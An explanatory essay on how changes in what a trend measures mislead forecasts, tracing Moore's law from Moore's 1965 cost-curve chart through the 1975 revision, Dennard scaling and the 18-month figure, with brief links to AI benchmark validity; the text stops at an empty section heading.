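# Metric Drift in AI Capability Trends: How a Changing Measure Misleads Forecasts

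## What a trend line measures and how the measure can change

In its popular form, Moore's law holds that computers double every 18 months. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who in 1965 plotted the number of components on the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. The popular form doesn't specify what doubles, and people have used it to refer to different things. According to Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the 18 months referred to the number of transistors on a chip in the 1980s, microprocessor power at the start of the 1990s, and computing power per dollar later that decade.

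These quantities grew at different speeds. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,250 transistors and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, a doubling about every 24 months, or a factor of roughly 30 per decade. Intel's own ratings of how many instructions its processors executed per second rose only about tenfold per decade for the first two decades, with a lot of scatter. The studies of prices available around 1990 suggested a fall of 20 to 30 percent a year after adjustment for quality, so the same money bought between 9 and 35 times as much computing after ten years. (Tuomi converts this to a halving every 32 to 45 months, but compounding gives 23 to 37.) Doubling every 18 months would mean a factor of about 100 per decade, so a planner who applied that slogan to processor speed would have expected about ten times too much.

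Metric drift occurs when the quantity a trend tracks, or what that quantity stands for, changes over time while the trend's name and line continue. Forecasts of artificial intelligence rest on trend lines like Moore's. Some track the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, others track scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and others track the length of the tasks an AI system can finish.

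### Straight lines and doubling times

To draw a trend line, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last one. In technology the vertical axis is usually logarithmic: equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same factor in every equal period. On such an axis it therefore climbs by the same distance in every period, which makes a straight line. If a quantity M starts at M₀ and doubles every T years, then

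$$M(t) = M_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log_2 M(t) = \log_2 M_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

T is the doubling time, and the slope of the line is 1/T doublings per year. For modest growth rates, T is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth, so 7 percent a year means doubling in about ten years. Moore's chart was of this type. The lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* that Moore had five points that fell roughly on a straight line, which he extended ten years ahead.

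Because T is in the exponent, small differences in T produce large differences in growth. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 102, and doubling every 24 months by 32. Even professional writers have confused these rates. *More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) pointed to a chart in *Physics Today* on which the line for Intel's processors doubled about every 26 months, while the caption described a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. A forecast based on the caption would predict about four times as much growth over a decade as one based on the line.

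Extrapolating a trend assumes that the process behind the growth will continue, and most arguments about trend lines concern that assumption. It also assumes that later values will measure the same thing as earlier ones, and that this thing will be as valuable to its users as it is now. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) argues that an AI benchmark result depends not only on the model but also on the benchmark version, the prompting method, the computing budget per answer, the scoring procedure and the date. A forecast for a specific date is therefore "a claim about a versioned measurement system", and any part of that system can change while the curve keeps its label.

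### Four forms of drift

Redefinition occurs when a measure keeps its name but starts to cover a different quantity, as when a household that has tracked its "food bill" for years begins to include restaurant meals. Moore's law was redefined on a large scale as it moved from transistors to speed to price. Tuomi points out that each step added a claim that the earlier version did not contain. Counting transistors requires no theory of what they do, but a claim about processing power involves time and function, a claim about computing power adds software and the rest of the machine's hardware, and a claim about price adds the market. Tuomi grants that any of these claims could have turned out true, but each needs its own evidence, and Moore's component counts are evidence only for the claim about transistors. Nor did Moore supply the famous 18-month doubling time. "I never said 18 months,"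 he remarked in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*; his own figures were one year and, from 1975, two.

Instrument change means replacing the test, task set or procedure while supposedly measuring the same quantity. For example, a new bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy will put a jump in its owner's weight record. Something similar happened to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American schoolchildren can do. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that the 1986 results suggested a substantial fall in reading since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. NAEP officials distrusted the result, held it back and tested again in 1988. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), they concluded that reading had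 slipped only slightly and then recovered. They attributed most of the apparent fall, with some caution, to asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and their report ended by advising against changing the measure when measuring change.

That advice is hard to follow for long. Zwick (1992) described a dilemma for surveys of this kind, which have to measure change but also keep up with what schools teach and with better ways of testing. A test that never changes will eventually cover material that nobody learns any more.

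In decoupling, the metric stays the same but its link to the benefit weakens. A student's log of hours at the desk can stay accurate while the student pays less and less attention. Tuomi quotes an example from Moore's own office. Moore's old 60-megahertz computer had run Windows 3.1 well enough, but a lot of things took longer on a 196-megahertz machine with Windows 95. The clock speed had more than tripled by the same definition of a megahertz, but the new software had used up the gain.

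On an uneven scale, equal steps at different points do not represent equal gains. Taking ten minutes off a five-hour marathon requires a few months of training, but almost no one alive could take ten minutes off a time of two hours and ten minutes. The same ten minutes is a larger gain for a faster runner, so a trend that moves up such a scale drifts even when the method of measurement stays the same.

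Mental testing has had this difficulty from the start. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published the first widely used intelligence test in 1905, conceded that it ranked children rather than measuring them as one measures length. They proposed to treat the ranking as a measure anyway, "for the necessities of practice". Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, discusses this alongside the later distinction between ordinal scales, which fix only the order of scores, and interval scales, on which the gaps are also equal. The distinction matters for trend lines because, if only the order counts, scores of 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years could just as well be 100, 400 and 900. Progress is steady in the first series and accelerating in the second, and we cannot tell from the test results which is right. The usual defence of treating ordinal scores as interval scores is pragmatic.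 Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick argued in 1968 that one may do so if the resulting scale proves useful. That seems reasonable, but a forecaster who relies on this argument needs some evidence that equal steps on the scale correspond to equal steps in something else.

One form of drift can cause another. In the late 1980s, computer makers agreed on a standard suite of programs, SPEC, for comparing the speed of their machines. Tuomi reports that they then learned to write compilers (the software that turns a program into machine code) tuned to those programs, so that some scores mainly reflected the skill of the compiler writers. This decoupling was part of the reason for the new suite of 1992, which was an instrument change.

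### Construct validity and scale drift

Anxiety can't be observed directly, so an anxiety test measures it indirectly. Psychologists call such an unobservable quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which test scores support claims about it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that testers have to investigate construct validity whenever no single criterion fully defines the quality being tested. Testers do this by checking whether scores relate to other measures and traits as expected. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a supposed anxiety test rise with sweating palms after bad exam news and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and are nearly unrelated to social class. If the scores had instead risen with social class and ambition, the test would probably have been measuring something other than anxiety.

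AI researchers have recently adopted these ideas about construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two-part check to models. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another, and the pattern of agreement should separate mathematics from other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's web of expected correlations (the "nomological network") over rival accounts of validity. Benchmarking practice lags behind this research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare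 results.

Most of this work asks whether a test is valid at one moment. For a trend, the test has to stay valid over the whole period, and a benchmark that supports a claim well in one year may support it badly five years later. Some changes of measure improve understanding, though, and Cronbach and Meehl discuss one such case, the thermometer. The idea of temperature began with how hot things feel. The mercury column roughly agreed with that sensation but proved more regular, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained the agreement. By then, the human sense of warmth was no longer the standard.

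Researchers have studied the effect of time most in school testing. Testing programmes write new forms of an exam every year and use statistical linking to place them all on one scale. Each link carries some random error. Moses notes that these errors build up along the chain and cause scale drift, in which a given score slowly comes to represent a different performance. *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) measured this drift in the SAT, the American college admissions test, by giving a 1994 form and a 2001 form again in 2005 and linking the two directly. The verbal scale had drifted upward and the mathematics scale downward, by a similar amount.

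Single questions can drift too. A question can become easier because schools have started to teach its topic, which is one of the causes of drift listed in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*. This makes trends harder to estimate, because the usual method relies on questions that appear in several years and behave the same in each. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* notes that they often don't. One way around the problem is to give questions from different years to a test taker that doesn't change. *Artificial test-takers as transformed controls* describes an experiment in which an AI system answered SAT mathematics questions from different years under identical conditions. Its results shifted systematically with the year of the questions, and because the system was the same throughout, the shift must have come from a change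 in the test's difficulty.

### Growth rates add

The effect of drift on a forecast comes down to simple arithmetic. Let M be the metric on the chart and U the benefit that people want to forecast, and let r be the conversion ratio, the amount of benefit per unit of the metric. Then

$$U = r \cdot M, \qquad g_U = g_M + g_r,$$

where each g is a growth rate. The second equation follows from the first because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Both are true by definition, since r is just U divided by M. The only empirical matter is how r moves, and a forecaster who reads U off a chart of M has assumed that it stays put.

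Suppose M doubles every two years for ten years, while r is constant for the first four years and then halves every four years.

| Year | Metric M | Conversion ratio r | Benefit U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.35 | 11.3 |

M grows by half a doubling per year throughout and ends 32 times higher. U grows at the same rate until year 4, when r starts to fall by a quarter of a doubling per year. U then grows by only a quarter of a doubling per year, so its doubling time rises from two years to four, and it ends about 11 times higher.

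A line through the M column passes through every point with zero statistical margin of error, yet a forecast of a 32-fold benefit based on it was too high by a factor of almost three. An analyst could not have detected the problem from M alone, because no statistic computed from M depends on r. Measuring U directly helps, but only late, because the two columns are identical through year 4. In year 6 the benefit is 5.7 where the line implies 8, and a shortfall of about 30 percent is easy to mistake for measurement error if U is something as hard to measure as useful work.

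Decoupling is a change in r, while redefinition and instrument change show up as breaks in M. If a new instrument that reads twice as high replaces the old one halfway through the same ten years, the first and last readings differ by a factor of 64, and the calculated doubling time is 20 months instead of 24. If the new instrument reads half as high, the factor is 16 and the doubling time is 30 months. Uneven scales are a more basic problem, because the equation needs an M for which "twice as much" means something.

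The forecast error can go in either direction. If r had doubled every four years after year 4 instead of halving, U would have grown about 91-fold, and the same flawless chart would have led to a forecast that was far too low. Computer prices are a real example of a trend line that understates progress. By Tuomi's figures, the median desktop computer sold in the United States cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978, so a chart of price alone would suggest no progress over two decades in which computers improved enormously.

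Redefinition in particular may make a trend look stronger than it is, because people who want a law to survive can apply its name to whatever is still growing. Tuomi thinks Moore's law owes part of its popularity to this freedom. But a writer who wants to announce the end of progress can also pick the quantity that has stalled. Kressel objects to this in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD. The shrinking of transistors is reaching physical limits, which has raised fears of a general decline in electronics, but engineers are still improving whole systems by stacking circuits in three dimensions and packaging chips closer together. A forecast based on transistor density alone would miss those gains.

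## Moore's law from 1965 to 1975: components at the lowest cost

Gordon Moore wrote the article that gave rise to Moore's law to persuade engineers to use chips. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon, whereas most electronics of the early 1960s consisted of separate parts that workers wired together. Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. In a conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, he recalled that only the military could afford chips at the time, and that he wanted people to see that chips would make electronics cheap. According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), the text began as an internal document meant to persuade customers to adopt Fairchild's most advanced products.

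That purpose explains why *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) plotted the chips with the lowest cost per component, rather than the largest chips anyone could build or the average chip on sale. A component could be a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor.

### The cost curve

A simple chip cost about the same to make whether it held five components or ten, because it used the same piece of silicon and the same package. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halved the cost of each. Packaging cost far more than the silicon, so manufacturers could save a lot by fitting more components into each package.

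Yield, the share of finished chips that work, limited these savings. Every added component is another place where a defect can ruin the whole chip, and the cost of the failed chips has to be spread over the working ones. At some point the losses outweigh the savings and the cost per component starts to rise, which gives the curve its U shape.

A simplified model (not Moore's own) makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose every chip costs F to make, and defects strike at random, on average one for every d components. A chip with n components then works with probability $e^{-n/d}$, and the cost per working component is

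$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n \, e^{-n/d}}.$$

This cost is lowest at n = d. Below that number, sharing F among more components saves more than the extra failures cost, and above it the failures win. With F at 100 cents, the model gives these costs per component, in cents:

| Components per chip | One defect per 50 components | One defect per 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 25 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
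| 50 | **5.4** | 3.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | **2.7** |
| 200 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

When the manufacturer halves the defect rate, the chip with the lowest cost per component has 100 components instead of 50, and that cost falls by half. Moore expected the number of components to keep rising and the cost to keep falling every year. He put the lowest-cost number at 50 components in 1965 and expected about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, added that the number had been about ten in 1962.

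Many engineers at the time doubted that yields would allow this. Only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked, so if failures were independent, at best one in 400,000 chips with eight transistors would work. But Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that a single defect was often large enough to ruin several neighbouring transistors, so eight transistors side by side all worked about as often as one did.

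### Five points and a forecast

The five points on the 1965 chart aren't labeled with the devices they stand for. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified the probable devices from a note in Moore's handwriting and a photograph taken for a 1967 talk (*Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, Laws, 2019). EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts. The line starts with a single transistor in 1959, followed by chips with 7 components in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. Fairchild made all five devices. The 1963 chip is the least certain, since the one in the photograph has 33 components. From 1959 to 1965, the count doubled about 5.9 times.

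Moore extended the line by ten years and projected 65,000 components per chip for 1975. He also checked that such a chip was physically possible. At the dimensions manufacturers already used, it would take up about a quarter of a square inch.

Moore's figures don't quite fit his rate of one doubling a year. Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004) that 50 components in 1965, doubling every year, would become 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. Moore gave 1,000 and 65,000. Taken literally, his three numbers describe growth that speeds up, from a doubling every 14 months in the first five years to one every 10 months in the next five.

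The numbers probably come from two different charts. A line that starts at one component in 1959 and doubles every year reaches 65,536 in 1975, which is surely where the 65,000 comes from. The 50 and the 1,000 are round estimates from the cost curves, and the same line would give 64 and 2,048. Neither of Halfhill's mismatches amounts to a full doubling, and they are hardly visible on a chart that spans sixteen doublings. Moore told Mead in 2005 that he "never had any idea it was going to be at all precise". Still, anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which of its numbers to use.

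### What Moore counted in 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the trend at an engineering conference. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) opens by stating that complexity had roughly doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. The new points fell close to the old line. The last one was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits in a charge-coupled device (CCD), a structure that moves small packets of charge from cell to cell. Moore counted two components per bit, or about 32,000 in total. This was half of what he had predicted, which put the chip one year behind his ten-year forecast of annual doubling.

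But the chart no longer showed quite the same thing.

| | 1965 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | Components on the most complex chips on sale |
| Devices plotted | One transistor and four Fairchild logic chips | Logic chips and arrays such as memories, in two transistor technologies |
| Latest point | About 60 components | About 32,000 components |
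| Basis of the forecast | Falling manufacturing cost | Chip area, fineness of features, design |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 12 months, slowing to 24 by 1980 |

The 1975 paper contains no cost curve and doesn't mention that Moore had switched from the chip with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chip. In 1995 he justified the switch by arguing that costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip at any time could not be much more complex than the cheapest. The argument is fair, and it suggests that he saw the two quantities as nearly interchangeable from the start. In the model above, a chip with twice the ideal number of components costs 36 percent more per component, and one with four times the ideal number costs five times as much per component.

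Moore started with the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. The plotted counts show the growth of this number accurately only if the ratio between the two stayed constant. If the ratio rose, the chart overstates the growth. Between 1965 and 1975 the plotted counts rose from 58 to about 32,000, doubling every 13 months. If the 1975 chip had four times as many components as the chip with the lowest cost per component, the lowest-cost number would have doubled only about every 17 months. Without a cost curve for 1975, we can't tell whether the ratio changed, so Moore's original forecast was never tested against the quantity it predicted.

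The kinds of chip changed too. Memories repeat one small pattern thousands of times, so they are easy to design and fill with components, whereas every new logic chip needs its own layout. Newer chips also used hardly any resistors, and in later decades people counted only transistors. Joining the early component counts to later transistor counts therefore changes the unit. For Laws's candidate for the 1963 point, which has 10 transistors and 8 resistors, the difference is less than one doubling.

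Moore later became more explicit about which chips he chose. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* (Moore, 1979) he called the curve the "envelope" of complexity and noted that most new chips fell well below it, including most of Intel's own. He also explained that the chart had no points between 1965 and 1968 because products anywhere near the limit had been hard to find. The two later chips in the 1967 photograph had 125 and 264 components by EEJournal's figures, which puts them almost exactly on the line. This is at least partial evidence that he did not leave out chips because they didn't fit. The curve shows what the best chips could hold, so a forecast for ordinary chips needs other data.

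### Why the rate fell

Moore divided the growth into its causes to see how long it could last. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area because manufacturers had reduced defects, and finer lines had increased the number of components per unit of area about 32 times. Together these factors explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

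$$65{,}000 \approx 20 \times 32 \times 100$$

The factor of 100 is a remainder, so any error in the total changes it. Moore calculated it from the trend line, but the 32,000 components he counted on the chip would have given about 50. Larger chips and finer lines account for 58 percent of the growth, measured in doublings. Moore rounded their share to half in 1975 and conceded in 1995 that it was closer to 60 percent.

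Moore expected chip area and line width to keep improving as before, but little was left to gain from cleverer design. The cells in a CCD memory were already side by side with no contacts between them, and he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from design, he wrote, the number of components per chip might double only every two years by the end of the decade.

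His own figures, a 640-fold increase over 16 years, implied a slightly faster doubling, about every 21 months, and in 1995 Moore judged that this slope had fitted later chips better than the two-year figure. His larger mistake was expecting the slowdown to wait until 1980. He knew Intel was developing CCD memories with four and sixteen times the capacity, and he assumed they would keep the industry growing at the old rate for a while. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging material was corrupting stored data, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to it. Intel never sold the larger memories, and the slope changed at once. Five more years at the old rate would have produced nearly six times as many components as an immediate switch to two-year doubling.

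The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online account of the law's origins, links the slowdown to the presence of more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories, in the newer data. If that were the reason, the slower rate would partly reflect a change in the mix of chips rather than in the technology. Moore's paper doesn't support this reading. He attributed the slowdown to the end of cleverness, and the chip that convinced him was a memory.

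### One law or several

There is a good case that Moore's law was a series of predictions, each of which replaced the last when the industry had outgrown it, although people tend to treat the decades of success that followed as the record of a single prediction. In 1965 chips had to compete with separate parts on price, and Moore's claim was about price. By 1975 the important chips were memories and microprocessors, which nobody could sensibly have built from separate parts, and he based the trend on manufacturing and design instead. Each version took over the record of the one before, so the name came to stand for a run of accuracy that no version had achieved alone. Halfhill complains more bluntly that Moore and various "trespassers" changed the definition to fit the data.

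His figures show how much the revision matters. Starting from 50 components in 1965, doubling every year would have put 27.4 trillion transistors on a chip in 2004, while doubling every two years would have put 37 million on it. Intel's largest processor that year had 592 million. Starting from the actual 32,000 components in 1975 and doubling every two years gives about 760 million, which is much closer. So the data for the most complex chips fit a doubling every year until 1975 and every two years after that, but neither rate alone fits the whole period.

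Mack also thinks the law has had several meanings, but he doesn't consider this a flaw. In his first phase, progress meant putting more components on a chip. Later it mostly meant making each transistor smaller and cheaper, even on chips that didn't need more of them. Around 1990 the industry accordingly stopped naming each generation of technology after the capacity of its memory chips and began naming it after the size of the features. Mack expected a third phase in which manufacturers would combine sensors and other non-logic parts with processors, though he warned that this phase has no regular schedule. His account is reasonable as history, but forecasters can't use it in the same way because success at shrinking transistors is weak evidence about the market for built-in sensors.

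A forecaster who learns that one source of growth is running out should lower the forecast, and Moore did this very well. He named the source, estimated how much of it was left, and gave a new rate and a rough date. Others could check all of this, and in 1995 Moore reviewed his own forecast in a paper that sets out what he "should have said" twenty years earlier.

When a forecaster announces a revision, one forecast ends and another begins, so readers can score each separately. Moore's 1965 forecast ran for ten years and ended a factor of two too high, which is excellent for a line through five points. His 1975 forecast had no track record when he made it. It got the new slope roughly right and the date of the change wrong by five years. When a revision is silent, readers can't score the two forecasts separately because they don't know the first has ended, and they credit its successes to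 the second.

By this standard, Moore announced only half of his revision, the new rate. He presented the counts from 1959 to 1975 as one continuous series and did not point out that the chips on it were now described only as "complex". Others soon dropped even that qualifier. When Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in *Science* in 1977, its label was "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", as if the points represented chips in general. Nobody announced the 18-month version as a revision either.

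## From 1975 to 2003: the law comes to mean speed and price

Moore's 1975 forecast was about the number of components on the most complex chips. Computer buyers cared more about speed and price, and within twenty years many people thought the law was about those. The confusion did little harm at first, because engineers had learned to make transistors smaller, faster and cheaper at the same time. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM published the rules for doing this in a 1974 paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

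### Dennard's scaling rules

According to *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999), the work began when IBM asked for a memory chip that cost about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of 1970. This required features about one micrometre wide, a fifth of the existing size. Dennard and Critchlow, his manager at the time, decided to shrink a transistor they already understood and keep the electric field inside it at the same strength, so that it would stay as reliable. Field strength is voltage divided by distance, so the voltage had to fall by the same factor as the dimensions.

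A transistor of this type is a switch. Voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a channel below it, and a thin insulator separates the two. Suppose engineers divide the channel's length L and width W, the insulator's thickness t and the voltage V all by a factor k. The gate's capacitance C (the charge it holds per volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by k:

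$$C \propto \frac{WL}{t} \;\to\; \frac{1/k^2}{1/k} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

The current I also falls by k:

$$I \propto \frac{W}{L}\cdot\frac{V^2}{t} \;\to\; 1\cdot\frac{1/k^2}{1/k} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

To switch the next transistor, this current has to deliver a charge of CV. The delay is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{CV}{I} \;\to\; \frac{(1/k)(1/k)}{1/k} = \frac{1}{k},$$

and the circuit can run at a frequency f that is k times higher. Each switching uses energy proportional to CV², so the power per circuit is

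$$P \propto C V^2 f \;\to\; \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k^2}\cdot k = \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

But k² times as many circuits now fit into the same area, so the power per unit of area stays constant.

The table shows this calculation for one generation of chips with k = 1.4. The last two columns show what happens if engineers shrink the dimensions but keep the voltage constant.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | k = 1.4 | Voltage fixed | k = 1.4 |
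|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per area | k² | 2.0 | k² | 2.0 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 | k | 1.4 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.0 | k³ | 2.7 |

Under Dennard's rules, a new chip of the same size has twice as many circuits, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat. The IBM group tested the rules by shrinking a 20-volt transistor fivefold into a 4-volt one, and the smaller transistor's measured behaviour followed the rules closely. Some of the audience laughed when Dennard presented the result in 1972, because the new transistor needed an insulator 20 nanometres thick and many engineers thought 100 nanometres was near the practical minimum.

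The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls the rules necessary but not sufficient for decades of growth in transistor counts. Without them, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. But they don't guarantee that manufacturers can print smaller features, or that anyone will buy the chips.

### Why nobody had to choose a measure

In Dennard's rules a single number, k, determines density, speed and energy. It also determines the cost per transistor, which falls by a factor of k² each generation if a square centimetre of finished chip always costs the same. If a generation with k = 1.4 arrives every two years, the number of transistors per area doubles every 24 months, speed doubles every 48 months and the energy per switching halves every 16 months. These trends are all straight lines on a logarithmic chart, with different slopes.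 Each slope can be calculated from any other, so the conversion ratio between any two measures changes at a steady, predictable rate.

The historical trends in transistor count and clock speed were even easier to confuse. Critchlow reports that over 25 years the number of transistors on leading microprocessors rose about 1,600-fold and their clock frequency about 3,000-fold. Transistor counts therefore doubled every 28 months and clock frequency every 26, so someone who applied Moore's law to clock speed would have made predictions about as accurate as someone who applied it to transistors.

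Dennard's rules don't explain why the two rates were so close, since under those rules speed grows half as fast as density. By Critchlow's estimate, transistors became only about 100 times faster between 1975 and 2000. A further factor of 30 came from better circuits, better processor designs and the benefits of putting more functions on one chip. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports the same gap between generations, with microprocessor frequency roughly doubling each time instead of growing by the factor of 1.4 that the rules give.

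Manufacturers did not follow the rules on voltage either. For years they kept chips at 5 volts so that new parts would work with old ones. Critchlow dates the general move to lower voltages to about 1990, while the microprocessor data of Horowitz and colleagues put it in the mid-1990s. In the simple theory, shrinking features from 2 micrometres to 0.5 (k = 4) at a fixed voltage raises power per area 64-fold. Real circuits sped up by less than the theory predicts, and manufacturers also switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no power except while switching. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type. Voltage then fell roughly in step with feature size, but power density still rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s, largely because designers raised the frequency so much.

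So transistor counts and speed tracked each other partly because of physics and partly because of savings that designers could make only once. Those savings ran out after 2003, but a chart of either quantity would have given no sign that this was coming.

### Eighteen months

Dave House, a manager at Intel for 22 years, explained the origin of the best-known figure, 18 months, at the Computer History Museum in 2005. According to Microprocessor Report's transcript, he said that doubling transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors", but that it allowed performance to double about every 18 months. Intel therefore promoted the 18-month figure, particularly while competing with makers of RISC processors, which used simpler instructions than Intel's. People then repeated it as a claim about transistors. At the same event, Moore credited House with "changing it to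 18 months", and House protested that he had always called the figure a corollary. Moore also credited House, a little less firmly, in an interview with Engineer Live.

Tuomi reports an earlier remark of Moore's that a colleague had combined the two-year rule with the increase in clock frequency. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed, the growth rates add:

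$$\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{72} = \frac{1}{18} \text{ doublings per month.}$$

Speed therefore has to double only every 72 months. Tuomi rejects this origin because, he says, clock speeds were rising too slowly in the 1980s, when people were already quoting the 18-month figure. His own data don't support the objection. They show desktop clock speeds rising about fourfold in the first decade, or doubling every 60 months. Combined with the two-year rule, that gives a doubling about every 17 months.

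It is doubtful that twice as many transistors do twice as much work. Intel's ratings in instructions per second grew much more slowly than a doubling every 18 months. But an instruction on a later chip could handle more data than one on an early chip, so performance could have grown faster than the ratings did, and nobody had a measure that would show how much faster.

The order of events is also uncertain. House remembers the number as a claim about performance that people later applied to transistors, but the uses Tuomi found apply it to transistors in the 1980s and to performance around 1990. House was speaking from memory, and salespeople may have used the figure for years before it reached print.

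Intel helped spread the confusion. In Intel's *Keynote Transcript* of a 1997 event, the host jokes that Moore went fishing to decide how often transistor counts double, caught 18 fish and settled on 18 months. In his keynote that year, Moore gave a doubling time of 18 to 24 months for processor performance. By April 2002, Intel's website stated that Moore had predicted in his 1965 paper that transistor counts would double every 18 months. Tuomi notes that Intel later removed all specific doubling times from the page.

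Other writers changed the quantity as well as the rate. A popular history of the computer industry from 1992 applied the 18-month doubling time to transistors per square inch, a measure that excludes growth in chip size. In Moore's 1975 analysis, finer lines had doubled density only about every three years. A 1996 World Bank report described chip density as doubling "every year or so" for 30 years, which would be a billionfold increase. The two-year rule would give about 33,000-fold. In 1997, Moore's interviewer at Scientific American treated the "potential power of a computer" as a consequence of the number of devices on a chip, joining the two with "and hence".

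Intel's pricing made the shift from performance to performance per dollar easy to miss. In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology* (Schlender, 2002), Moore said that Intel would introduce a faster chip at the top of its range for about the same price as the previous top model. When prices stay fixed, performance and performance per dollar grow at the same rate, so one chart can show the growth of both. This holds for a processor sold at a fixed price, but not necessarily for a whole computer, because the prices of screens, disks and memory followed other trends.

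### A forecast becomes a target

Moore told Schlender that the law had not driven Intel in its early years. Until the late 1980s or so, he could hardly bring himself to use its name. Engineers advanced the technology as fast as made sense, and the results stayed close to the curve. Intel deliberately pushed the pace only over "the last few generations", and sped it up by a third. Fortune (2015) describes the law as a guiding light for the industry and adds that Intel and others had to put considerable engineering effort into making it come true.

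Published roadmaps turned this ambition into a schedule. The American industry's 1997 roadmap projected supply voltages of about 1.2 volts and gate insulators 2 to 3 nanometres thick by 2003. Its international successor of 2001 extended to 2016. A chip maker depends on other firms for materials and machines, and with a shared list of dated requirements they all know what to have ready. Moore said in 2005 that companies also had a commercial reason to keep up, because a company that fell one generation behind had a disadvantage in both cost and performance.

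A good fit is weaker evidence when the trend is also a target. If companies spend more whenever the curve is about to flatten, its straightness partly reflects their willingness to spend. A new Intel factory cost about $2 billion in 2002, and by 2005 Moore put the figure at $3 billion. But factories were also processing larger wafers, and Moore thought the cost per unit area of silicon had fallen. If he was right, the industry was not simply paying more and more for its progress.

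Tuomi doubts that the law drove the industry's growth. He thinks outside inventions kept rescuing the industry, first calculators around 1970, then the IBM PC in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. He also points out that the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months, while its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate gives about a hundredfold increase and the second about a tenfold increase.

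This is good evidence that engineers didn't follow the slogan, but they could still have followed the roadmap's detailed figures. Moore believed that someone else would have plotted the curves if he hadn't, and that the industry might not have been very different. The size of the effect is unknown because there is no semiconductor industry without a Moore's law to compare with. The safest conclusion is that the target affected when new generations of chips arrived more than what was physically possible.

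### Tuomi's audit

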